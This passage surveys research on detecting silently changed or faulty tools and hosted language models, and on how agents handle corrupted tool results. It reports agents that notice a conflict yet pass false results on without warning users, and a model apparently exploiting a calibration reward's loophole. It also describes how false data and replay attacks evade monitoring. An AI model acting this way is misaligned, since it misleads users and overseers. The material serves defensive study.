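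Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the forced choice on stored responses from real tools, each with eight impostors that had copied its description. With at most 12 probes, the program picked the right tool 95.6% of the time, while methods that compare descriptions did about as well as guessing. Under the stricter rule that allows abstention, the program decided only 15% of the cases from the same evidence, all correctly.

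More often, a system has only one tool under a familiar name and needs to know whether it is still the same tool. It refuses the tool if the average difference between the tool's current and earlier answers, over m probes, exceeds the tool's normal variation by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), where δ is the error probability. At δ = 5%, this allowance is 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. A unit converter that returns one wrong field among several correct ones might have an average difference of 0.15, so 32 probes would not detect the change but 512 would. Counting any difference as 1 makes such changes much easier to detect. With this scoring, the altered converters scored 0.65 or more, and 32 probes were usually enough. But exact comparison works badly for tools whose answers vary from call to call, because it also counts harmless variation as a full difference.

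Changes that affect few inputs are hard to catch by either method. If a tool is wrong on one input in twenty, the average difference can't be much above 0.05, which is below the allowance even with 512 probes. In a separate test with every available probe, such changes went undetected on 14 of 22 tools. A tighter calculation caught them, but the researchers designed it after seeing these results.

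### How often real tools change, and what checking prevents

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers, pinned the servers' versions, and repeated the same probes eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools whose data had been updated. A recommender for Amazon's cloud documentation drifted steadily, from a difference of 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, while its recorded version stayed the same. The last three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. These servers accept a wide range of versions of a validation library, and their error messages had a different form after the reinstallation.

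None of the seven changes looked malicious, and most were probably harmless, so a detected difference is best treated as a reason to recheck the tool's answers. A check can miss real changes when it has few probes. A version limited to 32 probes, applied afterwards to the final set of responses, flagged only three of the seven. Three of the four tools it missed had only one recorded probe each. With one probe, the allowance is larger than the largest possible difference, so the check could not flag them.

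To test whether checking protects an agent, the researchers replaced four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. The replacements had identical definitions, but some of their tools returned wrong values. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B then worked through 16 tasks. The researchers also sent each of its calls to the original server to see which answers were wrong.

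| | No check | Check with up to 512 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers given to the agent | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks with at least one wrong answer | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

With the original servers, the check rejected nothing. The benchmark's task success score was 100% with and without the wrong values, so someone watching only that score would have seen no problem.

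All 20 remaining errors came from two tools whose changes no probe reached. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored by name. The probes used names that didn't exist, so both the original and the replacement correctly reported that there was no such matrix. The other tool converts units in batches, and the program could generate only seven distinct probes for it, none of which used an altered conversion. Running more probes doesn't help if none of them reach the change. Adding real calls from the agent's history to the probe bank would probably have exposed both changes, since the agent did receive wrong answers from these tools.

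Probing with the full check took about 500 calls for each decision. The exact comparison with 32 probes used a fifteenth as many calls and left 8 tasks with wrong answers instead of 9, so it is the better choice for tools with stable output. Probes also execute the tool, so they are safe only for tools that just read data or that run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where they can do no damage. If a tool's output depends on earlier calls, the system must reset the sandbox before each round of probes. Without a reset, a simple counter failed the comparison with its own earlier output because its count had continued from the previous round.

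### Testing whether a hosted language model is still the same

A language model needs a different comparison because it can give many different answers to the same prompt. Its provider may quietly store its weights at lower precision to save money (quantization), train it further, or replace it with another model. Its behavior can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

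*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to detect whether a service has changed or replaced its language model. The user compares the service's current answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model, or with the service's own earlier answers. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word), then compares the two sets using the maximum mean discrepancy. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights.

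In the summer of 2024, the researchers audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. They accepted a service if it matched the published weights at either of those two precisions, and 11 of the 31 matched neither. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Services that differed more from the original tended to have a larger gap in accuracy on coding problems, but the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in that gap, so the test can't replace a new estimate of the error rate.

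Later methods need fewer queries or are harder for a provider to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it by probability among many answers from a local copy of the genuine model, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025). If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The queries resemble ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily pick them out and send them to the genuine model. The test doesn't work for closed models, because the user must be able to run the genuine model.

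Some services also return the model's probabilities for each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports using them to detect a single step of additional training. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues get similar sensitivity from the output text alone. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. On a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely, and tiny numerical differences between runs determine which one appears. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that the same token always appears. The monitor finds five such prompts, records 50 answers to each, and later sends each prompt three more times. If both tokens are still equally likely, the probability of three identical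 answers is 1/4 for one prompt and about one in a thousand for each of the five prompts to give three identical answers.

On deliberately altered models, this method scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest competing method that also used only output text cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one change, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went to a 14-billion-parameter successor, but the other seven are unconfirmed. The method can't be used on some services because they have no usable prompts, and it fails where a provider hides the model's reasoning, because this also hides the first token.

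Very sensitive tests can raise alarms over harmless differences in hardware or software. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for such differences by testing against the whole range of legitimate ways to serve a model. Their audit met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services and detected a 10% rate of substitution with a few hundred requests, for a few cents per audit. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution from drift within a model that keeps its name. Methods for telling models apart often average out the variation within each model, which a drift monitor has to measure. The paper also cites earlier work that found software tests unreliable against subtle substitutions, so passing a test doesn't prove that a provider is honest.

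### Repairs that pass their checks and are still wrong

After a system detects that a tool has changed, it may have to rewrite the code that depends on it, and the rewritten code can fail silently too. For example, Python's `sum()` function adds decimal fractions more accurately from version 3.12 on. Summing ten copies of 0.1 used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0, so a program's totals may no longer match those in an old ledger. If a language model updates the program but leaves the addition unchanged, a test that sums 1.5 and 2.25 will miss the problem, because the result is 3.75 in every version.

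Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how often such checks let wrong repairs through. They built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In the main experiment, repairs were made by choosing among prepared code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and score it against hidden tests. A check on typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release note describing the change, cut this to 6.5%, and the check still rejected only about 1% of correct repairs.

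The researchers wrote both the unusual inputs and the hidden tests, which could have made the inputs look more effective than they are. To check this, they asked GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, to write up to three inputs per task after seeing only the release note and the visible requirements. With the model's inputs, 7.0% of wrong repairs passed, or 9.0% when inputs that happened to match a hidden test input were excluded. Two weaker models did not write good enough inputs to pass the study's planned test. Wrong repairs that imitate the old output on typical inputs were harder to catch, and about 17% passed even with the researchers' unusual input.

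In another experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. The table shows how many incorrect programs passed each check, counting only those that ran without errors.

| Model that wrote the repair | Typical input only | With one unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. The method also depends on a release note describing the change. If a hosted tool changed without notice, the system would have to use its probes to work out which inputs were affected before it could test a repair on them.

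## How language-model agents respond to unreliable tools

The methods described so far rely on a program outside the language model to count errors, send probes and change how much weight a tool gets. Many agents have no such program, so the model itself reads each tool's output and decides whether to use it, often with no record of how the tool performed in earlier tasks. How safe this is depends on whether the model can recognise a wrong output by itself.

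### A broken calculator

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models with a broken calculator on 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7). The calculator's answers had one digit changed, digits added or removed, or the sign reversed. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below what they could achieve without a calculator. Later studies of silent errors build on this test.

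A short disclaimer, which told the model that the tool could be wrong and asked it to verify the output, reduced the problem. These are the accuracies when the models reasoned step by step:

| Model | No warning | With disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer, which was wrong half the time. Without a warning, GPT-4 was right in 92% of cases and Command-R in 62%. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct answers too, so part of their apparent caution was indiscriminate. The larger models could reject most wrong answers even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. All the models missed far more errors when the correct answer was above a million.

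The researchers also tested whether two vision-language models could recognise mistakes actually made by a simulated household robot's object detector and action planner. Even with the best prompts, the models reached F1 scores of only 60 to 69 out of 100. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Giving Gemini a checklist of possible faults raised its score on the planner from 49 to 63, while adding confidence scores raised it only to 50. These natural errors were evidently harder to recognise than altered digits, although the test sets were small (490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs).

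### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

An agent normally follows a plan without anyone asking it to accept or reject each result. Kraishan tested this situation with 24 simulated tasks in areas such as travel booking, share trading and file management. Each faulty run contained one of the four faults described earlier, three loud and one silent. The fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally. The six models were an ordinary model and a reasoning model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.

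The experiment had 1,920 trials, including runs without faults. A language-model judge classified whether the agent had treated a tool's result as a problem, based on one tool call, its result and the agent's next message. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault. Its verdicts matched a human coder's on 86% of 92 trials.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
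| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The result in the second row looks much worse given the last row. If a system used the agents' complaints to detect silent faults, and one call in fifty was silently wrong, only about 4% of the complaints would concern a real fault at these rates. The agents also missed 41% of the wrong values, so their complaints can't replace an audit sample.

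Across all the faults, the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but showed no clear difference in how often they recovered. The drop in noticing was largest for Qwen, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a rule about reasoning models. Still, the results are enough to doubt that using a reasoning model can replace checking the tool.

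Kraishan counted a recovery when the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run. Agents recovered in 60.4% of silent-fault trials. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so the silent faults seem to have done little harm. But the measure covers only what the agent changed. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the user is misinformed even though the environment stays correct.

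### Wrong results in the final answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured what reaches the user. They tested 14 models with three tools and corrupted what each tool returned:

- For web search, they replaced the answer to a factual question with a plausible alternative. When the question was who is chancellor of Germany, for example, the results named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz.
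- For a sub-agent that summarized documents, they replaced one main claim with a false one.
- For a code executor that did arithmetic, they changed every number in the output by a factor of up to two, and reversed its sign in half the problems.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content reached the agent's final answer. A high rate isn't always a fault, since an agent should normally believe a search engine about recent events. The researchers therefore also calculated an override rate, the adoption rate on questions the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

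| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some overrides in web search are defensible, because a model that correctly remembers who holds an office can't be sure that person hasn't been replaced. But the override rate was above half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered Albert II after reading the altered results.

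Agents also accepted some implausible errors. They adopted an unrelated search answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, in 12.6% of cases, and an invented name or absurd value in 36.9%. When the researchers altered the code executor's numbers by more than a factor of two, agents adopted them 24.5% of the time.

The averages hide large differences between models. With the code executor, Meta's Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the plausible wrong results and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3%, while the four OpenAI models adopted 49% to 60%. With web search, Muse Glimmer adopted 68% and Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 41%. So a model that rarely adopts wrong results from one tool may often adopt them from another.

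Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%. They did better than the main group's average but were far from safe. The study didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may behave differently.

Errors also spread through longer tasks. Six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their accuracy was above 98% with correct tools and fell to between 20% and 26% when the tools for both steps returned plausible errors.

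### Agents that doubt a result and still use it

A model that adopts a wrong result may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and carried on. Yang and colleagues found many cases in which the model noticed. In the code test, two Qwen reasoning models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they gave the corrupted answer. Their reasoning contained the correct value in 73% and 64% of those runs. Only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content from search or code contained a warning to the user, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer.

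Six models adopted 40.2% of the corrupted numbers when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the same numbers came in the user's message. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the comparison doesn't isolate trust in tools. It does suggest that tests that put wrong information in a prompt can greatly underestimate how often a working agent adopts wrong results from its tools.

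These studies don't directly test whether an agent learns that a tool is unreliable. In Kraishan's study, the fault happened once per trial, which left the agent nothing to learn from. In Yang's, the tools were wrong throughout each task, with no earlier period when they worked correctly. Yang's agents could in principle have caught the faulty code executor by running a calculation with a known answer, such as 2 + 2, because it altered every number it printed.

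### Asking the agent to check

The obvious remedy is to ask the agent to check its tools, but the two 2026 studies disagree about whether this works. Kraishan added a line that asked the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. The agents noticed 60.6% of silent faults without the line and 59.6% with it. Yang and colleagues compared three instructions on six models and found that all three reduced adoption:

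| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

The first instruction had the largest effect on search and sub-agents, but it also made agents doubt correct results. Their accuracy with working tools fell from 94.2% to 90.9% in search and from 68.1% to 63.7% with sub-agents. The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy with any tool, so Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point.

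Several differences could explain the disagreement. Kraishan asked for a brief check in the middle of a long task and measured whether the agent mentioned a problem. Yang's instruction specified what to do about a conflict, and the study measured the final answer to a shorter task. An agent could improve on one measure without improving on the other, as the Qwen models' reasoning shows. Kraishan also tested the instruction on only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, with fewer than 100 silent-fault trials in each condition. The measured change is therefore uncertain by about 14 points either way, a range that includes an improvement as large as Yang's.

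The larger gains in *Tools Fail* came from an easier situation, where the model had one output to judge and a direct warning that the tool could be wrong. The results support including such an instruction because it adds little work, but not relying on it, since agents given the best instruction for each tool still adopted between 29% and 68% of the false results.

### Reliability labels and training

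An agent may largely ignore a reliability estimate that the system gives it. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to corrupted search results and told six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted 74.9% of the false answers labelled "High" and 70.3% of those labelled "Low". Numerical labels had even less effect, with 73.7% adoption at a reliability of 0.95 and 71.5% at 0.10. If 0.10 means that a source is right one time in ten, most models would have done better to answer from memory.

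The model mostly ignores a label that reports a tool's reliability, which is a strong reason to apply the estimate outside the model. If a search tool's error rate is too high, the surrounding program can withhold the tool's results, send the query elsewhere, or require a second source before the agent may answer.

Training hasn't yet stopped models from adopting false tool results. Yang and colleagues tried several common training methods on three open models, using examples from web search. Training on successful runs made the models less accurate when search results were correct, even when the runs showed an agent resisting false results. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one of two responses, worked best. It reduced how often Qwen3-30B adopted false results from 83.1% to 78.4%, but accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning that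 rewarded correct answers helped one model and made the other two slightly worse.

The models seem to contain information about corrupted results that they fail to use. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity just after the code executor returned a result. It separated correct from corrupted results with scores of at least 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also shifted the models' activity in the direction associated with corrupted results. A small shift made Qwen3-30B adopt fewer errors and give more correct answers, but the largest shift reduced accuracy in all three models, even when the tool was working. The classifier may be more useful as an alarm, although it requires access to the model's internals and might miss kinds of error outside its training data.

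### Rejecting correct results

Agents also sometimes reject a tool's correct result in favor of their own wrong answer. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that write and run code to solve mathematics problems. In one case, the code correctly gave 17 for a squared distance, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning. For every combination of four models and four data sets, at least 15% of the wrong answers were of this kind.

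Their remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration (ATTC), requires no training. It measures how confident the model was while writing the code. For each token it takes the probability of the model's most likely choice, and it combines these into a geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

A geometric mean gives low token probabilities more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 give 0.73 instead of 0.79. If C reaches a threshold, the program inserts an instruction to accept the result and answer. Otherwise, it inserts one to use the result to reconsider the reasoning and the code.

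Xu and colleagues tested ATTC on eight models and five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, with the largest gain in ReTool-32B, from 61.7% to 69.2%. The four models for which they report efficiency generated 5% to 11% less text, partly because they spent less of it disputing correct results.

These gains depend on a working code executor. ATTC estimates whether the model wrote the right program, not whether the executor ran it correctly. With Yang's corrupted executor, a model could write correct code with high confidence, and ATTC would lead it to accept the wrong number. A system should combine this method with probes of the executor.

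### Confidence after using a tool

Users and other programs may rely on the confidence that an agent states with its answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines how tools affect that confidence. It compares three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use tools. The table shows each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, where a well-calibrated model would usually state low confidence.

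| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts), search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts), search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics), code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model may take any results as support for its answer. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the search questions were all factual and the code questions were all mathematical. Even after using code, the model was still about 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers.

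The researchers then trained search agents with a reward for honest confidence. A common reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This has a loophole, because with q = 0 a correct answer and a wrong one both score zero. A model can avoid penalties by giving poor answers and stating no confidence in them. Their alternative keeps the two cases apart:

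reward if correct = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
reward if wrong = −β₂q²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 point and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, the expected reward is highest when q equals the true chance of being right. With both set to 1 and a 70% chance of being right, for example, stating 70% earns 1.19 points on average, while stating 100% earns 1.10. These are the results for the small model on Natural Questions:

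| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 |
| Squared gap | 22.3% | 0.091 |
| Separated rewards | 45.5% | 0.303 |

The agent trained with the squared-gap reward was the best calibrated but performed worst, and apparently used the loophole. The separated reward maintained accuracy and cut the calibration error by more than 40%, to 0.303, which is still above the level that *HALLMARK* treats as unreliable. The largest models in the study had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

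The training used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the improvement in calibration carried over to a live web search service. Neither test made the search tool less accurate partway through, so the results don't show whether the agent's confidence would fall if the tool got worse. A system that monitors tools should still score the agent's stated confidence against checked answers.

### Checking that an action took effect

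Tools that change something outside the agent raise a further problem. A request to send a message can time out after the server has already sent it. If the agent assumes that the call failed and tries again, the customer gets two messages. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper, a small program around each tool, that deals with such ambiguous responses:

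1. It attaches an idempotency key to the request. This is a code that lets a server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
2. If the response is ambiguous, it waits and then reads the current state to see whether the action took effect.
3. If the action took effect, it reports success. If it didn't, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key. If the state is unclear, it waits and checks again, up to a limit.

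The check has to cover the whole intended result. An invoice record may exist without an amount, so finding the record isn't enough.

The researchers tested a small Gemini model on two simulated office tasks, running each condition 25 times. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the server had received them, and other faults included delayed updates and partly completed actions.

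| Task and fault level | Duplicate actions, plain retry | Duplicate actions, wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

At the highest fault level, the wrapper also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but their figures for the customer task at low and medium fault levels narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the plain agent was prompted to retry without checking.

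In a separate run, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, succeeding about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the wrapper and 58% for plain retries. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check, and each retry is another chance for something to go wrong. The check can also be wrong if it reads an outdated copy of the data, which could lead to an unnecessary retry.

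Checking whether an action took effect after a timeout also improves the reliability estimate. A timeout shows only that no answer arrived in time. If the system records every timeout as a failed action, it will underestimate how often the tool's actions succeed, so it should wait for the check before recording the outcome.

### Keeping a record of how tools behave

An agent can learn from earlier calls only if something preserves them. RATED keeps a numerical record for each tool and uses it to rank them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, instead turn the record into written advice that the agent reads. Their program, ExpG, stores the following for every call:

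- the tool's name and definition, the task context and the input;
- the response, whether the call reported success, and how much time and text it used;
- ten yes-or-no judgements from a language model, with explanations, on whether the agent chose a suitable tool, gave it correct input and received a stable, expected response.

The ten judgements separate the agent's mistakes from the tool's failures. If the first six, which cover the choice of tool and the input, are all "yes" and the last four are all "no", the agent used the tool properly and the tool still failed. Calls with the same ten judgements form a group. After discarding duplicates and old records, ExpG selects examples from as many groups as possible, favouring the common ones.

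A second language model turns the selected examples into a short guide to what the tool does, when it works, its common problems and how to use it. The guide also includes averages such as the success rate and response time. ExpG files everything under the tool's name and supplies the guide when the agent uses that tool again. It normally puts the guide in the prompt, but if one kind of failure dominates the record, it puts the guide in the tool's definition, where it constrains the agent more strictly.

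Wang and colleagues tested ExpG on three benchmarks that cover choosing tools, calling them and using their responses. The table gives the average success rate across all three.

| Model | Without ExpG | With ExpG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.5% | 85.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with the guides did better than the 235-billion-parameter one without them. A few examples produced most of the gain. On tools with varied records, success rose from 77.3% with no examples to 82.3% with three and 86.7% with nine, then levelled off.

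The quality of the judgements matters more. In the main results, a large model, Qwen3-max, judged the calls and wrote the guides. When Qwen3-8B did both jobs itself, its gain on the hardest benchmark fell from 8.7 points to 3.9. Even a strong judge has no verified answer to compare with a tool's response, so it may record a plausible wrong value as a success. The guide would then recommend a tool that fails silently. Scores from an audit sample could correct these errors, at least for the calls the system checks.

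The gains also come mainly from better use of tools that work, such as telling similar ones apart or supplying the right input. The three benchmarks don't test what happens when a tool's reliability changes partway through, and ExpG could be slow to respond. It moves a guide into the tool's definition only when one kind of failure makes up at least 80% of the record. If a tool had 40 good calls and then broke completely, the guide would move only after 160 failures, unless ExpG discarded the old calls sooner. The guide in the prompt could mention the failures earlier, but its average success rate would still include the 40 good calls. Starting a new record when a change detector raises an alarm would avoid most of this delay.

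## When someone manipulates the evidence

A source's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy only if nobody chooses when it errs. Suppose a tool looks up prices for a purchasing agent and gives one wrong answer in 1,000. Of the agent's next 1,000 purchases, 999 cost $10 each and one costs $50,000. An error on a random purchase puts about $60 at risk on average, but if the tool's owner chooses where the error falls, the owner can put the full $50,000 at risk. The error rate is 0.1% in both cases, so even a perfect estimate of it is little help in judging the danger.

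Someone who knows how a test works can give false data exactly the form that the test overlooks, which an accidental fault is unlikely to have.

### False readings that fit the model

Power grid operators combine meter readings with a model of the network to estimate the state that best fits the readings. They then examine the residuals, the differences between the actual readings and those the estimated state implies. Residuals play much the same role as innovations in a Kalman filter. In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that false data can leave every residual unchanged.

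Suppose two lines feed a substation. A meter on each line measures its flow, and a third meter measures the total. The true flows are 40 and 60 megawatts, so the meters read 40, 60 and 100. If the first meter fails and reads 50, the operator sees that the line readings exceed the total by 10 megawatts. If someone instead adds 10 to both the first meter's reading and the total, the readings become 50, 60 and 110, which show no discrepancy.

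In general, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the list of unknown flows, the matrix H gives the readings that any set of flows should produce, and e is noise. Suppose the false data equals Hc, which is the change in the readings that a real change c in the flows would cause. The best-fitting estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly as before. No test of the residuals can detect the change, however sensitive it is. Mohammad (2018), in *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid*, notes that the attacker needs to know how the system is configured. He also describes a financial motive, since false line flows could alter local electricity prices to suit bids that the attacker had already made.

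The operator can prevent this by securing some of the meters against alteration. Securing any two of the three is enough, because falsifying the remaining one breaks the sum. If only the total is secured, an attacker can still change the other two readings to 50 and 50, which add up to the true total of 100. The whole state must be calculable from the secured meters' readings by themselves. This defence adds no false alarms, but a large grid may need a lot of extra hardware and maintenance.

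### A secret signal in the commands

An attacker can also deceive a controller by recording a sensor's normal readings and replaying them later, while the real process does something else. An innovation test may not detect this. According to *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021), detection depends on the gap between the controller's current estimates and those from the time of the recording. If the gap grows, a long replay eventually becomes obvious, but if it shrinks toward zero, the replayed readings soon look normal and the chi-square test can't detect the attack.

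In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence against replay attacks. The controller adds a small, secret, random signal to its commands and checks the sensor readings for the response. This method is now called physical watermarking.

Suppose a pump's flow varies around 100 litres a minute with a standard deviation of 2. The controller adds a secret random change to each command, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies that change by the next reading minus 100. With live readings, the product averages 1, because the flow rises when the change is positive and falls when it is negative. With replayed readings, it averages 0, because they reflect old changes, which are unrelated to the current ones. The table shows roughly how many readings the controller needs to catch 95% of replays with a 5% false-alarm rate.

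| Standard deviation of the secret change | Increase in the variance of the flow | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 litres a minute | 6% | 190 |
| 1 litre a minute | 25% | 60 |
| 2 litres a minute | 100% | 27 |

A stronger signal therefore speeds up detection but makes the pump less steady, even when nobody is attacking it. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) found the same trade-off in a simulated system of four water tanks, where a weak signal made replays hard to detect. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) suggests setting a limit on the loss of performance and choosing the signal that gives the best detection within that limit.

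False alarms are a second drawback. With one reading a second and a signal of 1 litre a minute, a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every 20 minutes. Using about 125 readings for each test would reduce that to one every day and a half, but would double the delay.

The secret signal can also help distinguish faults from attacks. In simulations for *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017), a sensor fault set off the chi-square test but not the watermark test, because the readings still contained the response to the signal. The distinction isn't perfect, because a meter that sticks at one value also stops responding, though its lack of normal variation would reveal the fault. The watermark test also misses an offset that someone adds to live readings, so it can't replace secured meters. It fails, too, if the attacker learns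 the secret signal.

When the system calls a software tool, it can put a new random number in each request and require a digitally signed reply that includes that number. This shows that the reply is new and comes from the holder of the signing key, though the answer in it may still be false.

### Sources that earn trust before abusing it

A source can behave well until the system relies on it. Suppose the system starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior and a tool passes 1,000 checks without an error, which puts the tool's estimated error rate at 0.1%. If the tool then starts returning false answers, the system could catch 51 in a row before the estimate passed 5%. The CUSUM test described earlier would raise an alarm after seven, however long the clean record.

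Discounting old results makes the estimate respond faster, but it also makes the effect of a detected lie fade faster. With a discount factor of 0.95, 45 correct answers remove nine-tenths of the increase that one lie caused in the tool's estimated error rate, and whoever controls the tool can then lie again.

One remedy is to make trust fall faster than it rises. For example, a system could add 1 point to a source's score for every verified correct answer and subtract 50 for every wrong one. A source with an error rate of 1% would gain about half a point per check on average, while one with an error rate above about 2% would lose points. The score also needs a ceiling, because otherwise a source could offset 20 deliberately false answers with 1,000 correct ones. A tool that is wrong by accident on 3% of calls would steadily lose trust even if that rate is acceptable for the job, so the penalty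 has to match the error rate the job can tolerate.

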